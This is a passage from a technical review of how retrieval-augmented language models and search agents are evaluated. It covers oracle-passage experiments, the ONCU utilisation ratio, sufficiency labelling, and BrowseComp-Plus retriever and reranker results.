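Several features of the experiment could have lowered the oracle score for reasons unrelated to a 7B model's ability to read.

The local models ran with 4-bit quantisation, which saves memory by storing each of a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. Pandey cites the Llama-3.1-8B results, obtained at 16 bits, as a check. These results show that retrieval can lower accuracy without heavy quantisation, but they can't confirm the 14.6% because that model wasn't tested in an oracle condition.

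*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) provides a better check, because it tests the same 4-bit format on Qwen2.5-7B. The model's score for finding items hidden in long texts fell by 29.7% at 64,000–128,000 tokens. At 8,000 tokens, averaged over five models, all the quantisation methods performed about as well as full precision. Pandey's passages are only 100 words long, so quantisation is unlikely to have caused the 7B model's failures. It may have hurt the smaller models more. Mekala and colleagues found that larger models in a family generally coped better, and they tested nothing below 7B.

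Exact-match scoring explains a little more. It counts an answer as correct only if it equals an accepted answer, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation. The reply that the Eiffel Tower "was constructed between 1887 and 1889" is therefore marked wrong when the accepted answer is 1889. Counting such replies as correct raises the 7B model's score on unknown questions from 14.6% to about 21%. A looser rule would also move some questions from unknown to known, so its effect on the net figure is unclear.

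The choice of oracle passage is a more serious problem. Pandey required only that a passage contain the text of the answer, not that it answer the question. For the question about Marta Quill's lighthouse, a report on a 1931 chess tournament would qualify. Pandey acknowledges that some passages may mention the answer only incidentally, and found that dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of them changed accuracy by no more than one point.

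The size of the collection suggests that the problem affects far more than 15%. Pandey sampled articles by title until the collection held about 2% of Wikipedia, so the article behind an NQ question had roughly a one-in-fifty chance of being included, and HotpotQA questions need two articles. Yet 75.6% of the questions had an "oracle" passage. Some facts appear in many articles, but most of these passages probably contain only incidental mentions. If so, many of the 7B model's refusals were sensible because the passage didn't contain the evidence.

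Consistent with this suspicion, the 7B model with the oracle passage answered 16.9% of unknown HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 12.5% of unknown NQ questions. If it had been reading real evidence, a single passage should have helped more on NQ, where one passage is usually enough to answer the question.

Other experiments with genuine gold passages produced much higher scores. Gao and colleagues tested the same Qwen2.5-7B model with a gold passage among random ones in 4,000 tokens. It scored 78.5% on NQ and 71.0% on HotpotQA, compared with 24.2% for the two combined in Pandey's test. Gao and colleagues used a more lenient language-model judge, but looser scoring accounts for only about six points of Pandey's shortfall on unknown questions. In *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Xia (2026) found that annotated evidence raised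 Qwen2.5-14B's word-overlap score on HotpotQA from 0.241 to 0.767.

No experiment has varied the passages, prompt, scoring and quantisation one at a time, so the exact contribution of each is unknown. The oracle passages are the most likely main cause. The 14.6% is best treated as a small model's accuracy when given text that mentions the answer but may not support it.

### Size, training and larger models

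Pandey claims that models below roughly one billion parameters can't answer from retrieved text at all. *Even Small Reasoners Should Quote Their Sources* (2025) introduces models of 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters that the developer Pleias trained on more than three million examples of questions with sources. On HotpotQA, with the sources supplied, they performed comparably to the best available models of 4–8 billion parameters, which makes the smaller one a counterexample to Pandey's claim. A general-purpose model under a billion parameters may well be useless with documents, as SmolLM2-360M was, but training can make a model of that size useful.

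The study makes a reasonable case that adding search to a small, general-purpose model won't necessarily make it more accurate. When search seldom finds useful text, the model can lose more correct answers than it gains. But search can help even a 7B model. In tests by Jin and colleagues, three retrieved passages more than doubled a 7B Qwen2.5 model's accuracy on NQ.

The experiment tested no model above 8B, and the trend across its sizes is a poor guide to larger ones. Qwen scored 10.0% at 1.5B and 14.6% at 7B. If scores kept rising linearly with the logarithm of model size, reaching 50% would take a model more than 100,000 times larger than the 7B one. But in the 4,000-token test of Gao and colleagues, Qwen3-Next-80B scored 94.0% on NQ and 85.0% on HotpotQA, and even Llama-3.2-1B scored 75.0% and 53.5%.

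Larger models also know more, so in the net formula they have fewer unknown questions to gain from and more known answers to lose, and even a small rate of loss matters more. But they can also answer a far larger share of their unknown questions when given the right passage. In the 2023 tests of Liu and colleagues, the gold passage raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 56.1% to 88.3%. Even if the model lost none of the answers it knew, it must have answered at least 73% of its unknown questions correctly, about five times the rate of Pandey's 7B model.

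## Measuring how much of the evidence's value is recovered: the ONCU protocol

A model's score with documents is hard to interpret by itself because the model may have answered some questions from memory. Pandey's 7B model, for example, scored barely higher with an oracle passage than with no documents. Xia proposes testing each model on the same questions four times, changing only the evidence.

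### Four conditions and one ratio

In the no-evidence condition, the model gets only the question. In the full-context condition, it also gets a set of passages containing both the gold evidence and distractors. In the retrieved condition, it gets the question and a few chunks that a search picked from that set. In the oracle condition, it gets the question and only the gold evidence. The instructions, scoring and model settings are the same in all four conditions.

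The score, S, is F1, a word-overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1. For a condition c, which is either full context or retrieved evidence, Xia defines:

ONCU = (S_c − S_no) / (S_oracle − S_no)

Oracle-reference normalised context utilisation (ONCU) divides the model's improvement in condition c by its improvement when given only the gold evidence, with both improvements measured against answering from memory. A value of 1 means that the model did as well in condition c as with the gold evidence alone, and 0 means that it did no better than from memory.

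Suppose two systems both score 0.60 with documents and 0.90 with the gold evidence, but their closed-book scores, from memory alone, are 0.10 and 0.50. The first has recovered (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 0.625, of the available gain, and the second (0.60 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 0.25. Subtracting the closed-book score isn't enough either. If documents add 0.30 to both systems' scores, but gold evidence would add 0.40 to one and 0.80 to the other, they have recovered 0.75 and 0.375 of the available gain.

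With full context, r in the accounting identity is 1, so ONCU reflects reading alone. With retrieved evidence, it reflects both search and reading. If a model read retrieved evidence as well as isolated evidence, and matched its closed-book score whenever the search failed, its ONCU would equal r. A value of 0.6 could therefore mean that the search found the evidence for 60% of questions and the model got its full benefit, or that the search always succeeded and the model got only 60% of the benefit. Telling these apart requires measuring retrieval separately.

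### Where the ratio breaks down

If gold evidence doesn't raise the score above the closed-book level, the denominator is zero or negative, and ONCU has no meaning. Xia groups the questions by features such as type, marks groups where this happens as invalid, and averages the rest. On HotpotQA, 9 or 10 of the 38 groups were invalid for each of the three main models. All the invalid groups consisted of comparison questions, which a model can often get right by picking one of the two things named.

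A small positive denominator is also a problem because it can make the ratio extreme. On Pandey's figures, the 7B model gained 2.2 points from the oracle passage and lost about 5 from dense retrieval, so its ONCU would be about −2.3. To handle such values, Xia clips the ratio to between 0 and 1 in the main results.

ONCU can also exceed 1, because the oracle condition isn't a true upper limit. Annotated evidence may omit a neighbouring sentence or an alternative name that a retrieved chunk includes. In the synthetic tests, Qwen2.5-14B scored higher with retrieved chunks than with the gold evidence alone, and the unclipped ratio was 1.079.

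ONCU also depends on how the results are averaged. Gemma3-12B's published full-context ONCU on 2WikiMultiHopQA is 0.37, but applying the formula to its overall scores gives 0.48. The plain scores are therefore a safer basis for conclusions than small differences in ONCU.

A more basic limitation is that ONCU does not measure failures to use gold evidence supplied on its own. A model that scores 0 from memory and 0.30 with either the gold evidence or the full context gets a perfect ONCU of 1. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) illustrates the problem with two tasks. On finding a paper's hypothesis, the gold paragraph raised the score from 0.50 with the best retrieval set-up to 0.73. On finding the statistical evidence, it raised the score from 0.29 to 0.52. The gain was 0.23 on both tasks, but the models still got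 only about half marks on the second, often because they got variables or numbers wrong. Anyone using ONCU should always check the oracle score as well.

### Opposite results on synthetic and real questions

Xia tested Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B on 200 synthetic questions with contexts of 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, 200 HotpotQA questions and 500 from 2WikiMultiHopQA. The retriever ranked chunks by word overlap and returned three.

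| Questions | Model | No evidence | Full context | Retrieved | Oracle | ONCU, full | ONCU, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Synthetic | Qwen3-14B | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Synthetic | Gemma3-12B | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
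| HotpotQA | Qwen3-14B | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| HotpotQA | Gemma3-12B | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Qwen3-14B | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Gemma3-12B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.22 |

Three retrieved chunks outperformed the full context by a wide margin on the synthetic questions, but the full context did better on both sets of real questions. Llama3.1-8B and Mistral-Small3.1-24B showed the same reversal.

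Searching is easy for the synthetic questions because three chunks picked by word overlap nearly always contained the evidence, so any difficulty must come from reading the long context. Evidence for the HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions is harder to find, in the same way as for the question about Marta Quill's lighthouse. The three chunks included all the gold passages for only 54% of the HotpotQA questions and 37% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions. *NovelHopQA* (2025), a test on whole novels, reports that models failed to complete a chain of reasoning when even one necessary chunk was missing.

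Xia's figures allow a rough check on how much of the loss came from the search. The check assumes that a model earns its oracle score whenever the search returns all the gold passages and its closed-book score otherwise. Each cell in the next table compares the predicted score with the actual one. Xia also tried a dense retriever returning 16 chunks.

| Questions | Search | All evidence found | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
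|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Word overlap, 3 chunks | 54% | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.56 |
| HotpotQA | Dense, 16 chunks | 75% | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.66 / 0.60 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Word overlap, 3 chunks | 37% | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.44 / 0.40 | 0.49 / 0.40 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Dense, 16 chunks | 76% | 0.63 / 0.47 | 0.62 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.48 |

With three chunks, incomplete retrieval accounts for nearly the whole loss on HotpotQA and most of it on 2WikiMultiHopQA. In the last row, the stronger search doubled the share of questions with complete evidence, but scores rose by only 7–9 points and ended 15–19 points below the prediction. Meanwhile, the share of retrieved passages that were distractors rose from 3% to 51%. On the same questions and with the same models, better search seems to have shifted the bottleneck largely from retrieval to reading. The check is crude,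 because partial evidence sometimes helps and the questions with complete evidence may be easier or harder than average.

Xia concludes that stronger retrieval narrows the gap to full context but does not reverse it. This understates the effect of a further test, in which a second model reordered up to 128 candidate chunks and passed on as many as 24. With the best reordering set-up for each model, the gap fell from 10–22 points across the five models and two datasets to 6 points or less, and on HotpotQA Llama3.1-8B did slightly better with retrieved text than with the full context. However, choosing the best of seven set-ups on the test questions themselves somewhat overstates retrieval's performance, and 24 chunks may be close to the full context.

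Newer models also lose a lot of accuracy when the search returns only part of the evidence. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, searched 609 news articles for MultiHop-RAG questions, each of which needs two to four facts. The top ten chunks contained at least one gold fact for 82% of the questions but all of them for only 19%, so this search looks good or bad depending on the recall measure. On 50 of the questions, GPT-5 scored 60% with the top ten chunks and 86% with all the gold articles mixed with 20 others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 48% and 82%, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 44% and 78%.

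The two conditions draw on different pools of documents, so the gap between them doesn't measure retrieval loss alone. The ten chunks held all the facts for only 28% of the questions, so GPT-5 answered at least 32% of the 50 questions correctly without a complete set. A no-evidence condition helps to show whether it relied on memory, partial evidence or luck.

### Length, position and a possible fault

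To see how reading declines with length, Xia generated 3,200 more synthetic questions, with the evidence placed in each tenth of the context in turn. These are the full-context ONCU values:

| Context length (tokens) | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.791 |
| 8,000 | 0.599 | 0.618 | 0.543 |
| 16,000 | 0.301 | 0.300 | 0.307 |
| 32,000 | 0.163 | 0.150 | 0.157 |

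With three retrieved chunks instead, the two Qwen models scored about 1.00 and Gemma about 0.84 at every length. The evidence's position had an even larger effect than length. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-14B scored 1.000 when the evidence was in the last tenth, 0.431 when it was in the tenth before that, and at most 0.055 when it was anywhere earlier.

This is a much steeper decline than Gao and colleagues found for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, even with 128,000 tokens of random passages. Xia's figures are also suspiciously regular, because from 8,000 tokens upwards, Qwen2.5-14B's score multiplied by the length is always roughly 4,800 to 5,200. A model that received only the last 4,800 tokens of every input would succeed only when the evidence was near the end, and would score about 1.00, 0.60, 0.30 and 0.15 at the four lengths.

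The software may therefore have cut off the start of the longer inputs. Xia set it to accept 32,768 tokens, which should have prevented this, and left 32,000-token contexts out of the main comparison as a precaution. In a separate synthetic test with the same range of lengths, the two Qwen models answered 76–77% of questions correctly from the full context, more than would normally be possible if the inputs had been cut. But that test ran from a different script, so it doesn't rule out a fault in this script. A log of how many tokens the model processed would show whether the inputs were cut. Without one, the full-context half of the synthetic results is less certain than the retrieval losses on real questions.

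Even if the decline is real, it doesn't appear in the strongest models. Banerjee and colleagues hid two linked facts among unrelated sentences in up to a million characters, roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length. The surrounding sentences were easy to tell apart from the evidence, so the experiment tests length and position but not hard distractors.

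### Sorting questions by whether the context suffices

ONCU needs questions with marked gold evidence and known answers. Joren and colleagues need neither to judge whether a context is sufficient. They then count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately for questions with sufficient and insufficient context. These are the results for 115 difficult questions that people labelled by hand, of which 63 had sufficient context:

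| Model | Sufficient: correct / declined / wrong | Insufficient: correct / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% / 1.6% / 14.3% | 9.6% / 50.0% / 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% / 4.8% / 12.7% | 23.1% / 61.5% / 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% / 11.1% / 3.2% | 9.6% / 53.8% / 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% / 3.2% / 25.4% | 9.6% / 55.8% / 34.6% |

The first three models, all from 2024, used sufficient context about equally well. When they failed, Claude usually declined to answer, while Gemini usually gave a wrong answer. ONCU doesn't capture this difference because a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero. The groups are small, though, so a single question is worth nearly two points.

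The labels can also be used to estimate r in the accounting identity. On MuSiQue, a language model judged the context sufficient for 44.6% of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 83.4% of those correctly and 49.5% of the rest. Out of 100 questions, it would get about 7 wrong with sufficient context and 28 wrong without it, so the second group would account for about four-fifths of its errors.

That conclusion depends heavily on how sufficient context is defined. According to MuSiQue's annotations, the 20 paragraphs supplied with each question include everything needed to answer it. By that standard, r is close to 1 and nearly all the errors are reading failures. Joren and colleagues label a smaller share of contexts sufficient. They cut the context to 6,000 tokens, but allowing 10,000 barely changed that share. A likelier cause is that their definition doesn't let the reader supply a missing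 link. One of their examples asks who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context names the voice of Mickey Mouse but doesn't say that the game belongs to that series. Most people would make the connection, but the context is labelled "insufficient".

The labels can also be wrong, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly with sufficient evidence and 10% without, and a tenth of the labels are wrong in each of two equal groups, the measured rates become 82% and 18%. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) tested labelling on matched pairs, such as the same question with a needed passage present or replaced by a distractor. A leading model using the prompt from *Sufficient Context* ranked the sufficient version higher in 78.4% of pairs, where guessing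 would give 50%. This is well short of reliable, but the pairs were deliberately hard, and the figure measures something different from the 93% agreement that Joren and colleagues found.

A yes-or-no label also can't describe partial evidence. If the search finds only Quill's biography, the context is labelled insufficient, just as if the search had found nothing, though another search is now far more likely to succeed. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) raises the related case of a question with several parts, only some of which the documents cover. The right response is to answer those parts and decline the others, but a single label for the whole question can't show that.

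*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) replaced the correct answer in a gold passage with a plausible wrong one, and counted only a refusal as correct. Under the definition of Joren and colleagues, that context is still sufficient, because it supports a plausible answer. A model that does not already know the fact has little reason to doubt the passage, so counting its answer as a reading failure seems harsh.

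### What the two methods can identify

Sufficiency labels are practical because a working system can use them before it answers. Declining every question with insufficient context would lose many correct answers, so Joren and colleagues combined the label with the model's own confidence to predict which answers would be wrong. Declining those questions raised the share of correct answers among the remaining ones by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. Instructing a model to decline works less well. The 12 small and medium-sized models that Chen and colleagues tested still answered 40.0–99.3% of questions with insufficient evidence, and some also refused more than a quarter of those with sufficient evidence.

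The two methods complement each other in diagnosing why a system fails. Sufficiency labels separate wrong answers given with enough information from those given without it, but they don't subtract what the model remembers, so a model may get credit for using a passage it never needed. ONCU subtracts memory only on average, so it can't show whether a passage caused a particular answer, or whether a correct answer in the oracle condition came from the evidence or from memory.

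*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) sets a stricter standard for crediting retrieval with a correct answer. The model must be unable to answer without the evidence, and supplying the evidence must change its answer. Citations don't meet this standard, because a model can cite a source for something it already knew. CounterMem, a system the survey describes, comes closer by removing the retrieved evidence or replacing it with contradictory evidence and checking whether the answer changes.

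Xia claims only to measure behaviour, and tests five open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters. The tests use only HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions whose supporting facts could be matched to particular passages, which probably favours questions with clean evidence. Xia also tried to sort individual errors into types, such as failing to locate the evidence and failing to combine it, but the automatic labels matched the final human judgement on only 154 of 300 errors. The four-condition scores are therefore a better guide than the labels to where these models fail.

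## When finding the evidence is the limit: BrowseComp-Plus

In Xia's tests, the search only had to pick chunks from a small set of passages prepared for each question. A search agent has to write its own queries and find a few documents in a large collection. *BrowseComp-Plus*, which appeared in August 2025 and in revised form at ACL 2026, measures how well agents do this. It offers the strongest evidence that search limits these systems more than reading does.

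### A fixed collection with known evidence

The questions come from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI designed to be very hard to answer but easy to grade. One asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, including one who was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another who holds a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. The question never mentions bread, and confirming the answer requires the publication itself and web pages about two of its authors.

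BrowseComp supplies only questions and answers, so a team based mainly at the University of Waterloo had to find the evidence. They gave OpenAI's o3 each question with its answer and asked for web pages that supported every clue. Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages, marking the text that justified each clue and searching for replacements where something was missing. The team dropped questions without complete evidence and some that were ambiguous or flawed, which left 830.

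BrowseComp-Plus has an average of 6.1 evidence documents per question, which together make up the question's gold evidence. The benchmark uses "gold" only for the documents that contain the final answer, an average of 2.9 per question, so "answer documents" is a clearer name for those. To find hard distractors, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and collected the Google results. This gave about 76 distractors per question and 100,195 documents in all.

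The fixed collection matters because live web search changes from day to day, and commercial search engines don't disclose how they rank pages. If an agent's score on the live web rises by five points, the cause could be the model, the search engine or new pages, including pages that leak the benchmark's answers. With a fixed collection, researchers can change the retriever or the agent while keeping the other fixed. They also know which documents hold the evidence, so they can measure recall or give the evidence directly to the model.

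The team acknowledges one bias in the benchmark's construction. Because o3 proposed the first set of pages, the surviving questions may be ones whose evidence an OpenAI model finds easily.

### Changing only the retriever

In the 2025 experiments, each search returned five documents, and the agent saw only the first 512 tokens of each. The table shows accuracy with no search, with BM25, with a stronger dense retriever (Qwen3-Embedding-8B, from Alibaba), and with all the evidence documents placed in the context.

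| Model | No search | BM25 | Dense retriever | All the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.18% | 55.90% | 70.12% | not tested |
| o3 | 19.52% | 49.28% | 63.49% | not tested |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 3.13% | 28.67% | 42.89% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.42% | 15.54% | 36.14% | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.86% | 14.58% | 35.42% | 93.49% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.96% | 3.49% | 10.36% | 83.25% |

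Newer systems have since beaten every score in the two middle columns, but comparing those columns is still useful because only the retriever changed. Every model improved, and Claude Opus 4 more than doubled its score. GPT-5 gained 14 points while making slightly fewer searches.

The last column shows how much room for improvement remained. GPT-4.1 got 54 questions wrong when it had all the evidence, and annotators confirmed that the documents supported the answer in each case. Applying the ONCU formula to accuracy, GPT-4.1 with the dense retriever recovered (35.42 − 3.86) / (93.49 − 3.86), or 0.35, of the accuracy it gained from having all the evidence. Qwen3-32B recovered only 0.11. Both models are far better at answering these questions from supplied evidence than their scores as search agents suggest.

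How much the retriever contributes depends on the collection. The team added 9.7 million educational web pages, making the collection almost a hundred times larger (the August 2025 version of *BrowseComp-Plus* gives the factor as ten, apparently a mistake). Qwen3-32B then scored 5.42% with BM25 and 7.11% with the dense retriever, so the dense retriever's lead shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. The team correctly concludes that a larger collection doesn't change which retriever is better, but it may change the size of the gap. The type of question also matters. In *T-Search* (2026), which tested one search agent with several retrievers, BM25 came last on BrowseComp-Plus and first on two other benchmarks.

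The amount of evidence found depends on the agent as well as the retriever. Qwen3-32B made 0.94 searches per question, although its prompt told it to use the search tool, and no retriever could find all six documents for a bread-making puzzle in one search. With the whole question as the query, the dense retriever's top five results contained 14.5% of the evidence documents, and BM25's contained 1.2%. The agent has to keep searching, and some models do so only when they reason at length. With the same dense retriever, gpt-oss-120B made 2.2 searches at low reasoning effort and 18.4 at high effort. Its recall rose from 22.50% to 52.63%, and its accuracy rose from 24.94% to 42.89%.

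### What the oracle test leaves out

Placing the evidence in the context guarantees retrieval and also gives the model whole documents, which average about 5,200 words, whereas a search agent sees only the first 512 tokens of each. When the team gave GPT-4.1 a tool for opening full documents, its accuracy rose from 35.42% to 43.61%, even though it used the tool fewer than twice per question. Truncated text therefore accounts for some of the 58-point gap between its search score and its oracle score.

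The oracle test contains no distractors, so its score of 93.49% measures u only in a clean context. When it had to search, GPT-4.1 made about nine searches per question with five results each, which returned up to 43 excerpts. At its measured recall, only about two of those would have been evidence documents. The experiments of Gao and colleagues suggest that u will be lower among forty misleading excerpts.

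Researchers could use the collection for a better test by keeping all the evidence in the context and adding the hard distractors in steps. All 76 distractors for one question would total almost 400,000 words, so the test would have to use extracts or a sample. Even the evidence alone overflowed Qwen3-32B's context on 50 questions, which accounts for more than a third of its errors in the oracle test.

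Noise in reading is still unlikely to explain most of the gap. When Liu and Zhu compared agents on the same hard web questions, the agents missed some answers when they had to read the evidence among noise, but nearly all of them when they failed to find the evidence.

### Why accuracy divided by recall is not utilisation

BrowseComp-Plus reports recall next to accuracy, so it is tempting to divide one by the other and call the result u. These are the figures with the dense retriever:

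| Model | Accuracy | Recall | Accuracy ÷ recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36.14% | 50.84% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 70.12% | 78.98% | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.42% | 36.89% | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-120B, low effort | 24.94% | 22.50% | 1.11 |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.36% | 7.80% | 1.33 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the ratio measures something else. By this measure, Qwen3-32B would also be the best reader in the table and Claude Opus 4 the worst.

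Recall here is the share of a question's evidence documents that the agent retrieved at any point, averaged over questions, whereas r in the accounting identity is the share of questions for which the agent retrieved enough evidence. Suppose two questions have six evidence documents each. An agent that finds all six for one question and none for the other has a recall of 0.5, as does one that finds three for each. The first agent has complete evidence for one question, while the second may have enough to answer both or neither, depending on which documents it found.

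Accuracy can exceed recall because an agent often doesn't need all the evidence. An agent that finds the bread-making publication may recognise it as the answer without seeing the pages about its authors, and so answer correctly with a recall of one third. It can also answer correctly from memory with a recall of zero. And some useful documents are unlabelled, because annotators couldn't check 100,195 documents against 830 questions. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives unlabelled duplicates of the evidence as a reason accuracy can exceed recall.

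The 512-token limit instead lowers the ratio of accuracy to recall, because a document counts as retrieved even if the useful part lies beyond the text the agent saw. For 86.5% of questions, at least one answer document contains the answer within its first 512 tokens. For the other 13.5%, an agent without a tool for opening documents could have perfect recall and never see the answer, and the low ratio would look like poor reading.

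Since these errors work in opposite directions and their sizes vary between models, even comparisons between ratios are unreliable. Claude Opus 4 and gpt-oss-120B at high effort had similar recall, 50.84% and 52.63%, but gpt-oss-120B was almost seven points more accurate. This could mean that gpt-oss-120B read the evidence better, but Opus cited 72% of the evidence documents it retrieved and gpt-oss-120B only 56%, which suggests the opposite. To measure u, researchers need to know for each question whether the text the agent saw was sufficient, and then count correct answers among the questions where it was.

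Accuracy can improve much more than recall. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) compared a new agent design with a standard agent that uses search tools, averaging over five recent models. On BrowseComp-Plus, recall rose by 1.4 points, from 55.44% to 56.87%, while accuracy rose by 7.3 points, from 48.12% to 55.45%. The new agents also ended with about half as much text in their context. Finding more evidence documents can explain little of the accuracy gain, and the shorter context is a plausible cause of the rest.

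### Gains from better search in 2026

The simplest way to improve search for an existing agent is to rerank the retriever's results. In the original experiments, a reranker sorted the top 20 candidates and passed on five. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 35.42% to 47.11% and its recall from 36.89% to 51.46%, with the same number of searches. The accuracy gains probably don't come from r alone, because each evidence document the reranker moves into the top five also displaces a less useful one, which makes the results easier to read.

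In *Rerank Before You Reason*, Sharifymoghaddam and Lin (2026) asked whether computing power is better used for reranking or for the agent's reasoning. They ran gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B on all 830 questions at three levels of reasoning effort, with 10, 20 or 50 candidates to rerank. Moderate reranking often improved accuracy more than extra reasoning did.

An ordinary retriever or reranker sees only the agent's latest query, which can be vague. An agent looking into Marta Quill's lighthouse might search for "lighthouse electrification date", which fits hundreds of pages, even though its reasoning just before that query names Stennick Point. In *AgentIR*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a retriever that reads this reasoning along with the query. On BrowseComp-Plus, it beat a dense retriever of the same size combined with a language-model reranker by about 10 points. The gain held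 for three agents, and the retriever's training didn't use the benchmark. The team left the agents unchanged, whereas other researchers train the agent and retriever together.

*ACARE* (2026) applies the same idea to reranking, with a 4-billion-parameter model that takes the agent's task and reasoning as input. Agents using it were more accurate and made fewer searches than agents without a reranker. Its retrieval quality was clearly better than that of the reranker it was built from, but agents' average accuracy only matched or exceeded what they achieved with the older model. Once the top results are fairly good, making them more precise seems to improve answers less.

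The largest recent gain for a strong model comes from *SOARS* (2026), which added a fast relevance model to six agents without any training. With GPT-5.4 Mini, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 73.9% to 84.7%, while the average number of searches fell from 23 to 14. The added model judges results against both the original question and the latest query. It also picks out the relevant passages from long documents, so the agent may get better passages as well as better documents, and the 10.8-point gain can't be credited to reordering alone.

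Other experiments suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the choice of passages. *UniCoRn* (2026) tested compressors, which shorten retrieved documents to the parts that seem relevant, under a 512-token cap. One compressor improved gpt-oss-120B's accuracy by 7.7 points, to 48.5%. Another, XProvence, removed about the same share of the text but lowered accuracy to 29.2%. Recall of evidence documents stayed within about a point and a half of the uncompressed level, so the agent apparently received the wrong parts of the documents it found. Adding a reranker to the better compressor raised accuracy by a further 16.0 points.

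Context management, meaning the rules for what stays in the agent's context, can improve accuracy as much as better search. Vuong and colleagues improved both for a 30-billion-parameter agent. Better search raised its accuracy from 62.61% to 70.84%, and context management brought the total gain to 17.51 points, of which search contributed a little under half. In *ClueFlow* (2026), changing only the context management of one trained model raised accuracy from 28.55% to 41.81%. The best rule discarded old material once the context passed 64,000 tokens. These results support Lu and colleagues' view that agents are overwhelmed by their own search results. But clearing the context also leaves room for more searches, so some of the gain may come from finding more evidence.

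The best scores are now close to GPT-4.1's oracle result. In March 2026, LightOn announced 87.59% in *The Bloated Retriever Era Is Over* (2026), 7.59 points above the previous best. Its retriever has 149 million parameters, and some of the retrievers it beat are 54 times as large. In October, *When Connectivity Misleads* (2026) reported 93% for OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna on a sample of 100 questions. The agent used a map of links between documents to guide its search, and its accuracy fell to 80% without the map's structure or the ability to explore outwards from documents it had found. A score of 93% on 100 questions is compatible with a true value from about 86% to 97%, so it may not beat LightOn's. The 13-point drop is more informative because it shows that a 2026 model can still depend heavily on help with search.

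Small differences between such results mean little. The benchmark's leaderboard on Hugging Face lists two scores for the same GPT-4.1 run with BM25, 15.3% from one judge model and 14.58% from another. *AgentIR* notes that rerunning gpt-oss-120B with newer software gave a higher score than the one in the original paper.

A high score can also reflect memory. GPT-5 answered 26.18% of the questions with no search, far more than most models of its time, and the Waterloo team suspects that it and o3 had seen BrowseComp in training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that agents could answer up to 44.5% of the original BrowseComp questions without tools, and that they based more than half of their queries on their own guesses rather than on leads from earlier results. If a model starts at 44.5% and reaches 85% with search, search can account for at most about 40 points. Remembered answers can also be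 wrong, which is why *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) replays models' own mistakes to them on BrowseComp-Plus.

### When the collection has no answer

Better search can't help if the collection lacks the answer. A search tool will still return its top five results, so the agent receives irrelevant text with no sign that the search failed. *LiveBrowseComp* reports that when researchers removed the supporting evidence, agents did worse than they had when answering from memory.

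Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, studied what agents do when a search tool reports failure. They used BM25 to search 21 million Wikipedia passages for 257 questions from NQ and 300 from HotpotQA. For each question, they deleted the articles with the gold evidence and any other passage that contained the answer. This sets r to 0 in the accounting identity, so accuracy equals v and every correct answer comes from memory. Instead of returning irrelevant passages, the tool reported that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information.

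The table compares the ordinary tool with this refusal message. Each figure is an average over the two question sets.

| Agent | Declined to answer | Wrong | Right from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% → 94% | 82% → 5% | 4% → 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% → 100% | 62% → 0% | 5% → 0% |
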